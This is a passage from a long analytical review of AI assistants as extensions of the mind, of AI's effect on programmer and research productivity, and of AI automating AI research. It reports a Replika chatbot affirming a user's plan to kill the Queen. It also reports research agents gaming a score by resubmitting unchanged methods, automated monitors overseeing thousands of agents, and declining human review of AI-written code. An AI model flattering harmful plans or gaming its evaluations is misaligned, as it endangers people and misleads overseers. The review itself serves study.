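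The sense of authorship is the weak point. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to write, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse. Researchers could test how reliable the feeling is by giving different people different suggested endings to the same unfinished sentence. If people offered "abstruse" and people offered "pretentious" both said the word was exactly what they had meant, the feeling would be poor evidence of where the opinion came from.

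Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go furthest towards integration. They argue that designers should treat AI as part of the self, and make it safe by regulating the person and the AI together instead of controlling the AI from outside. People would still set goals and judge results. They warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over the authority to decide what is true without reflecting on it. To measure how closely the two are joined, they propose, among other measures, mutual information, which is how much can be learned about one's decisions from the other's. But this measure is the same in both directions, so it would be equally high whether a person copied the assistant or the assistant had learned to imitate the person, even though only the first would be surrender.

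### Can a user check and still rely on it?

On these positions, an assistant becomes more like Otto's notebook as its user checks its answers less, but she also takes on more of its errors.

The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because people sometimes check their own memories too. If Inga wonders whether the museum closes on Tuesdays and looks it up, her memory is still part of her mind. A user can also trust an assistant more on some subjects than others, for instance by accepting its everyday French sentences but looking up its idioms. Margondai and colleagues suggest separating constitutive extension, where endorsement is automatic as it is for Otto, from adaptive extension, where the user's trust matches how often the tool is right.

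Adaptive extension is probably the best way out of the dilemma, but it demands a lot of the user. She has to know where the assistant makes errors, learn this again whenever the provider changes the model, and keep enough of her own skill to recognise a mistake. Evidence collected by Margondai and colleagues suggests that people find this hard. In one study, radiologists read mammograms along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, and more experienced readers were also affected, though less. In another study, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and on average did no better with them. Recruiters who had a better AI read job applications less carefully than those who had a deliberately imperfect one. These studies didn't involve chatbots, but chatbot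 users also have to decide when to defer.

Checking also depends on remembering what needs to be checked. Gutoreva and colleagues discuss source monitoring, which is how people keep track of where information came from. Someone who reads an assistant's answer in March may recall it in June as something she knows. If the answer was wrong, the error is now in her own memory, and even a philosopher who thinks the mind is confined to the skull would call it her false belief.

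### When the error is shared

Osler describes how the second half of the dilemma works while the assistant is still in use. She treats distributed cognition as a matter of degree, so a tool is more a part of someone's thinking the more they use it, trust it and adapt it to themselves. Her example is LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot that saves their conversations. He asks it for his favourite places in New York, and the list includes the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist. He searches Manhattan for a museum that he "remembers". The chatbot might also generate a picture of him standing in it.

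Twin Otto also went to the wrong place, but he had written "51st Street" in his notebook himself, whereas nobody had written down the Yankee Museum. Osler locates Otto's false memory, like his true ones, in the process that runs through Otto and the chatbot together, and calls such cases distributed delusions. If a standing belief requires past endorsement, however, Otto never had one about the Yankee Museum, and he formed a false belief only when he read the chatbot's answer.

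In other cases the error begins with the user. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks exchanging messages with "Sarai", a companion chatbot on the app Replika, about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and Sarai replied that he was well trained and that his plan was wise. On Christmas Day he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Police arrested him, doctors judged that he had psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

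Osler observes that Chail could have kept his plans in a journal, but a journal wouldn't have agreed with him. She argues that a chatbot is both a cognitive artifact that stores and develops ideas and a "quasi-Other", something people respond to as they would to another person even when they know it isn't one. Psychiatrists have long noticed that people with delusions often don't act on them. Osler suggests that Sarai's replies may have made Chail's belief feel shared, and so helped turn it into action. She presents this as speculation, and a single case can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

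She argues more generally that a chatbot is a poor check on what users say about their own lives. She describes asking Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother was hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepted the story and suggested talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer. Such a reply is not independent confirmation, because it relies on the user's own account and can carry over any errors in it. Better fact-checking would catch an invented museum, but an assistant has little to compare with a user's account of a family quarrel.

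Bye and Kuhlmann object to companies and regulators treating people attached to chatbots as deluded. People who protested the loss of GPT-4o said they knew what it was and that something in the exchanges mattered to them. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions dismissed this testimony as a symptom without showing that they knew better. Their position is compatible with Osler's argument, which doesn't require users to mistake a chatbot for a person. Attachment isn't a delusion, since a distributed delusion requires a false belief that the exchanges create or sustain.

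Osler accepts that the main lessons hold without her framework. Either way, understanding how the belief grew requires reading weeks of messages, because no single false answer explains it.

### A model with its own notebook

So far the assistant has been a person's notebook, but a language model can also have a notebook. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built "Digital Andy", a language model that answers questions about the extended mind. They used retrieval-augmented generation rather than retraining the model on Clark's writings. The system fetches information from an outside store, and the model uses it to answer. The store works as an external memory, so they ask whether Digital Andy is itself an extended cognitive or computational system.

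In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) calculates how much a model gains from an organised store of this kind. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Mainen treats one context window of text as a page and counts how many pages the model must read to find a particular item.

If the store has *N* pages in no known order, the model may have to read all *N* to find an item, and on average it reads (*N* + 1)/2. With a tree-shaped index, each index page divides the remaining pages among *b* branches and points to the right one, so finding the item takes at most log_b(*N*) + 1 reads, with the logarithm rounded up. For a million pages and 100 branches, the model reads three index pages and then the page itself, compared with an average of about 500,000 reads without the index.

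The index saves more reads when a model keeps adding its own notes. Suppose it writes one page at each of 1,000 steps and has to find one item each time. Without the index it may need 1 read at the first step, 2 at the second, and so on up to 1,000, for a total of 500,500. With the index it needs no more than 3,000.

The mathematics of indexes is much older than language models. Mainen's contribution is to apply it to the context window, and his result rests on several assumptions:

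- The model knows nothing about a page before reading it, and the large totals are for the worst case.
- The model looks things up by exact name, not by similarity of meaning.
- A good index already exists, and something keeps it up to date at low cost.
- Only reading counts as a cost, so the theorem doesn't cover how hard it is to use what the model finds.

Mainen tested the idea with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. With 500 random entries spread over 50 pages, the model typically read 21 pages without an index and one page with an index. It was right 94 per cent of the time in both cases. When Mainen shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell to 58 per cent. The model had relied on the false index, much as Otto would rely on a forged entry in his notebook.

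It could also ignore a good one. When the entries were encyclopedia facts that were probably in its training data, and the index had two levels, the model often answered from its training without opening the page. With 200 entries, it was right only 27 per cent of the time. Mainen attributes this to familiarity with the facts, but the same model got every answer right with the same facts and a single-level index, so familiarity alone wasn't enough to cause the errors. He repeated some of the tests with the stronger GPT-5.4, which made no errors, but those tests used only random entries.

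Mainen invokes the parity principle to argue that the files do for the model what a larger context window would do. This is true of finding information but less clear for reasoning about it, since a larger window would let the model compare many pages at once, while the files supply them one at a time.

An assistant that keeps notes about its user combines both arrangements, because the user's notebook is also the model's. The saved notes meet the four conditions better than any other part of the assistant, but the user normally reaches them through answers the model generates. Even if LLM-Otto's list were stored perfectly, the Yankee Museum could still appear in the model's reply. Mainen recommends using language models to build an index and ordinary software to look things up in it. If Otto's assistant worked this way and showed him the stored page, he would get back the words he had once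 endorsed, as he does from paper.

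## Does AI assistance make researchers and programmers more productive?

Researchers can compare how much people get done with and without an AI assistant, whether or not the assistant is part of the user's mind. This comparison is also the first test of whether AI makes the people who improve tools more productive. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, who leave detailed records of their work and build many of the tools other people use.

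### Slower, but feeling faster

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. The trial tested AI tools available from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

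Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think they were working faster.

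Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting and reading the AI's output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took 9 per cent of their time, and waiting took 4 per cent. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting, so checking added to the time but can't explain the slowdown alone. The programmers also accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, so much of the effort of asking for them was wasted.

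Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed programmers down more on the tasks they knew best. They caution that their analysis of causes is speculative, and that AI could well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial's main strength is that the programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI. When they were allowed to use it, they wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per hour of expected work, so measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a gain.

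### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. By then many were using agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the same data and estimates a time saving of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent for tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

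METR considers its own figures unreliable. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others did unrelated work while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

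The missing people and tasks are probably those with the most to gain, so the true saving may well be larger. METR thinks AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much. The refusals don't show much either, because the programmers in the first trial had also thought AI was helping them.

### A company that doubled its output

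Company records avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers. In June 2025 the technical chief of a software company with several hundred engineers asked them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can check before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor at first and then mostly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

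Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The main estimate is that by April 2026 output was about 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since the average effect of adoption ranges from 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method.

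The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. He and his colleagues still treat the result as an upper bound on what other companies should expect, because this company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. In its older code, where conditions were closer to those of METR's first trial, the gain was only about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

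The number of pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period, and the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99, even though people were reviewing more pull requests in total.

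The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't exclude slower harm, such as code that becomes hard to maintain because nobody understands it. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

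Open-source projects also show some decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with AI. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Newcomers and outsiders got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster than a project's core members did, whereas core members got faster approval for work done without AI.

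### Much more code, somewhat more software

After a change is merged, more steps remain before it becomes part of a program that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the whole process with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and two kinds of agent, one that works while the developer supervises and one that works alone. A commit is a batch of changes that a developer records together, and a release is a version packaged for users.

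| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +20% |

Agents that work alone add about another 34 per cent to commits. The best-known result from Demirer and colleagues' study combines all three tools, for a total of 180 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases. But Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that they didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents can't release software directly. A fairer comparison leaves these agents out of both totals, and the gap is still very large, with about 140 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases.

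The percentages are averages over developers, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a gain of 100 per cent. With agents working alongside them, the least active quarter of developers gained 217 per cent and the most active quarter 62 per cent, so total code must have grown by less than the averages suggest. People may also adopt a new tool just as a busy period begins. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of 23 per cent. Even if Docker caused none of that rise, it would explain only a small part of the 109 per cent gain with agents.

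Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh effort, much of it human. How well one can make up for a shortage of the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they put at 0.25, a low value. If the earlier stage delivers *A* times as much and the human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

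(θ*A*⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in what it receives. Suppose θ is a half. Doubling the supply of code then raises the output of the next stage by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26. Most of the possible benefit arrives with the first doubling, after which the people at the next stage hold everything up. The limit works much like the one on speeding up part of an engineer's job.

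The model describes the pattern well but is not independent evidence for its cause, because Demirer and colleagues chose the value of 0.25 to fit the shrinking gains. It also holds human effort at each stage fixed, whereas a developer who saves time writing code can spend it on reviewing.

People also have to find and use new software. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them.

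### More papers, on fewer topics?

The evidence on scientists covers a longer period but mostly concerns older kinds of AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 for signs of AI methods (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). They found them in about 311,000 papers, less than 1 per cent. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

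The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but because nobody assigned these scientists to use AI, those who adopted it may still have had more money, better data or more helpful colleagues. Most of the papers used methods such as image-classifying networks rather than assistants that draft text or code.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers spread over 4.63 per cent less of this space than samples of other papers. AI papers are still a small share of science, so this does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much, but the narrowing could matter more as the share grows. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plentiful data, which suggests that using AI is influencing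 which questions scientists choose.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a shift the other way with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which scientists otherwise have to establish by experiment. They report that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on other proteins. The two findings are compatible because many AI methods need existing data, and so draw scientists to well-studied areas, while AlphaFold supplied information that was missing. Scientists still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate, apparently using the predictions to help. Hill and Stein found no sign yet that early drug development had moved to the newly accessible proteins.

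Hao and colleagues also found that teams using AI were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists (two on average, compared with nearly three in other teams). Ship navigators learn to catch other people's errors by first doing those people's jobs. Junior scientists also learn from the work they do, so if AI takes over that work, a field may produce more papers now but have fewer people who can judge them later.

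### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

Before coding agents existed, psychologists and computer scientists had run many experiments on people making decisions with help from AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

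This is a harder test than METR's, which compared people with AI to people without it. Suppose a doctor classifies 70 per cent of scans correctly, a program 85 per cent, and the two together 80. The program has helped the doctor, but the hospital would get better results from the program alone, because the doctor must be overruling some of its correct answers.

According to MIT Sloan, people and AI working together were most likely to succeed on tasks that people did better than the AI, and on tasks that involved creating content. The first finding makes sense if people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to accept help with it. It also means a combination that works today may stop being worthwhile as the AI improves.

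Those results come from older systems, and participants may have had little chance to learn how to use them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a follow-up to the meta-analysis, argues that people can't adapt how they work with AI unless the setup helps them learn, and calls for experiments that test this directly. For example, a doctor who found out after each scan whether she or the program had been right could learn when to defer to it.

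### Is checking now the slow step?

The studies of programmers suggest that AI has shifted work as well as saved it. Programmers spend less time writing code, so a larger share of their time goes to describing what they want, checking the result, choosing between versions and fitting the code into a larger program. Hutchins would expect this of a tool that changes the task instead of strengthening the person. Science may be similar. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a comparison between adding AI to research and widening a road when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

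Poor tools are a rival explanation, and a good one for METR's first trial. Demirer and colleagues found that, among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits jumped after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. But better tools have not closed the gap between code written and software released. Agents increased lines of code by over three times as much as autocomplete did, but releases by only twice as much.

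Selection can bias the results in either direction. In METR's second trial, the keenest AI users did not take part, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were far more productive than their coworkers even before they used AI. A simple comparison of the two groups would have counted that difference as an effect of AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record.

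Organisations may also need time to adapt. He and colleagues point out that computers raised productivity in the 1970s to 1990s only when firms reorganised their work around them, and that the gains at their company were still growing nine months after developers adopted AI. They can't tell how much of that growth came from practice and how much from better models, which arrived over the same months. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the likelier explanation. METR's first trial found no clear sign of learning during the programmers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but that is little time to change how one works.

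The company had already found one way to adjust, which was to let most changes go ahead without careful human review. Human review then no longer limits the pace, but the code is only as safe as the automated review that replaces it. If the AI that reviews a change tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it, its approval is weak evidence that the code is correct. Researchers could compare human and automated review by planting known faults in pull requests and counting how many each catches.

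### Do the gains reach the people who build AI?

AI assistance makes people better at improving their tools only if it raises their productivity in toolmaking, not just in producing apps. This might happen at a company whose engineers use an AI system to build its successor. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what this implies for research, which involves more than coding. In all of the models, a researcher's effective output more than doubled. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

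The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. The GitHub developers who adopted agents also wrote about eight times as many lines, but their releases rose by 20 per cent. An eightfold rise in code can therefore come with a small gain in productivity. This doesn't refute Kwa, because Anthropic's researchers do different work and don't measure it in releases.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to measure the amount of work in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that, by these estimates, would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. If the estimates are sound, this is a better measure than counting lines of code, but a change that would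 be slow to reproduce isn't always worth making. A more direct measure would be how long the engineers take to get from one version of Codex to a clearly better one, including time spent deciding what to change and testing whether it worked.

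## When does the tool become the improver?

An engineer who uses Codex to improve Codex is working with a tool that may one day improve itself without her. Chess players have already seen a similar change. In about twenty years, chess programs went from easy opponents to useful partners, and then to beating the best human players.

### Chess with a computer at hand

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion later that year, played 32 chess computers at the same time and won every game. His lead soon disappeared, as he recounts in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010). He narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. In 2003 he drew matches against two programs running on commercially available servers.

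After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov tried playing with computers instead of against them. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a PC beside the board, running a chess program of their choice. Kasparov called this "advanced chess", and an extract in *On the rapid proliferation of powerful chess software* (2010) gives his aim as the highest level of chess ever played. A month before the match, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov's explanation was that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are too few to prove this, but Hutchins would expect it of a tool that takes over part of a task, since a player gains little from being good at the part the tool does.

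In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, which people could enter in teams with other players or computers. The prize money attracted several groups of strong grandmasters, according to a passage from Kasparov quoted in *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). Teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the tournament. They were skilled at getting their programs to look deeply into a position. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes his conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong player with a machine and an "inferior process".

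The result fits Hutchins's account of the navigation team, but it comes from a single tournament. Nobody entered the amateurs' three computers without the amateurs, so we can't tell how much of the success came from their procedure.

A person working with a computer may be in any of three situations. In assistance, the person does better with the computer than alone. In partnership, the two together also do better than the computer alone. In replacement, the computer alone does at least as well as the two together. The León match shows assistance at most, because no program played alone. The freestyle tournament is evidence of partnership. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people and AI on average did not achieve partnership.

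In 2006 the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to a chess program, or engine, running on ordinary hardware, and engines on mobile phones can now beat the strongest players. These results come from people playing against engines, so they don't show whether a person working with an engine still adds anything. To find out, we would have to compare the pair with the same engine running alone on the same hardware, and there is little controlled evidence of this kind. The closest substitute is correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and consult engines, and where top-level games now nearly always end in draws. We would expect this if the players added nothing, but also if engines already play so well that neither a person nor a better engine has much left to add.

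A person who works with a tool can end up being replaced by it without getting any worse at the task. Suppose an engine chooses a bad move in 10 of every 100 difficult positions. Its human partner corrects 6 of the 10 bad moves but also replaces 3 of the 90 good moves with bad ones, so the pair makes 7 mistakes instead of 10. A later engine makes only one mistake in 100. If her rates stay the same, she prevents 0.6 of a mistake on average and adds 3.3, so the pair makes 3.7 mistakes where the engine alone would make one. At these rates, she stops being useful once the engine goes wrong in fewer than one position in 19. She could avoid doing harm by overruling the engine less often, but she would also contribute less.

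### What the AI companies report

A chess engine can play without a human partner, but playing does not by itself produce a better engine. Staff at AI companies, however, use their models to develop the next ones, so they are improving the tool they work with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up this work.

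Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The studies of programmers showed that the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Checking is again the difficulty, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside the company.

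In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI takes no part in a task, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large pieces of work under close human direction, and "leads" at level 4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By August more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a level 5 system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

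According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorting them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models as raters. Two Claude models could easily apply the same lenient standard for what counts as leading. Outside researchers could check this by rating a sample of the tasks by hand.

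Even if the ratings are right, 26 per cent is a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If staff used to give Claude an instruction every ten minutes and now give it one every hour, a task could move from "collaborates" to "leads" without finishing much sooner. One new model could also move many kinds of task to "leads" at about the same time, so the share can rise much faster than the model's usefulness.

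It is also unclear how closely people supervise the work that Claude leads. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of those to people. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, not bad research. The person who set a task may read much more of the result, but nobody could follow 30,000 agents as closely as a plotter follows two observers.

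OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people still setting the priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help.

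### Two papers that the experts rejected

Both companies measured their own work and mostly counted tasks that somebody had already defined. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whole projects instead. It used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question but not its findings. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and access to powerful chips for experiments. One of each paper's original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

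The agents repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a forecast on this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

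The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the original authors had first tried, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents had spent less than half of their model-use budget when they finished. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used the whole budget in just over two days, and most of the failures recurred.

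Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. But they released the reviews and some of the logs for others to check. The reviewers' complaints about poor data and unsupported conclusions also don't seem to depend on a dislike of AI.

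### Problems that come with a score

AI agents do much better when they can measure their progress. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that agents outperformed human researchers on one well-specified problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later extended the approach to ten ways AI systems fail to behave as people intend, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes.

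For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small model, ran the training for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again. The agents could see one another's results and reuse the code. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

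(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks by multiplying these fractions and taking a root (the geometric mean). A method that scored 0.8 on two benchmarks and zero on a third would get about 0.53 with an ordinary average but zero with the geometric mean, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared them with proposals from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while each winning method was the best of about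 150 attempts. In a more informative comparison, the agents started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

Human input therefore added nothing measurable to the choice of a first idea, so the tool had replaced people in that one step. People had still chosen the failures, built the tests and written the rules. The rules were needed because a monitor found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, including cases where an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

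Anthropic also reports a test of whether a weaker model can help build a stronger one. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours they found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The test covered only the ten failures, and nobody checked whether the gains would last through lengthy further training on other tasks.

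*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such results will carry over to the rest of alignment research. Many important alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe. In chess, a bad plan usually loses the game, but the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no such signal, only reviews they didn't know how to use.

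### How much faster is the research?

People at AI companies pass two of the four tests for an upgraded improver fairly easily. They apparently improve their systems faster with AI than without it, and because those systems are tools, the gain extends to toolmaking. The size of the gain is less clear. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

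This seems to conflict with the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported in a survey earlier in the year, and with Kwa's estimate that a researcher's effective output had more than doubled. Part of the explanation may be that people overestimate how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, points to the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

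But the figures could also be compatible, because research takes more than labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Suppose each input affects the pace of research in proportion to its share of the cost. If every researcher became four times as productive and nothing else changed, research would speed up by a factor of about 1.6, the cube root of 4. To double its pace, the company would need researchers who were eight times as productive.

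### Does each gain lead to the next?

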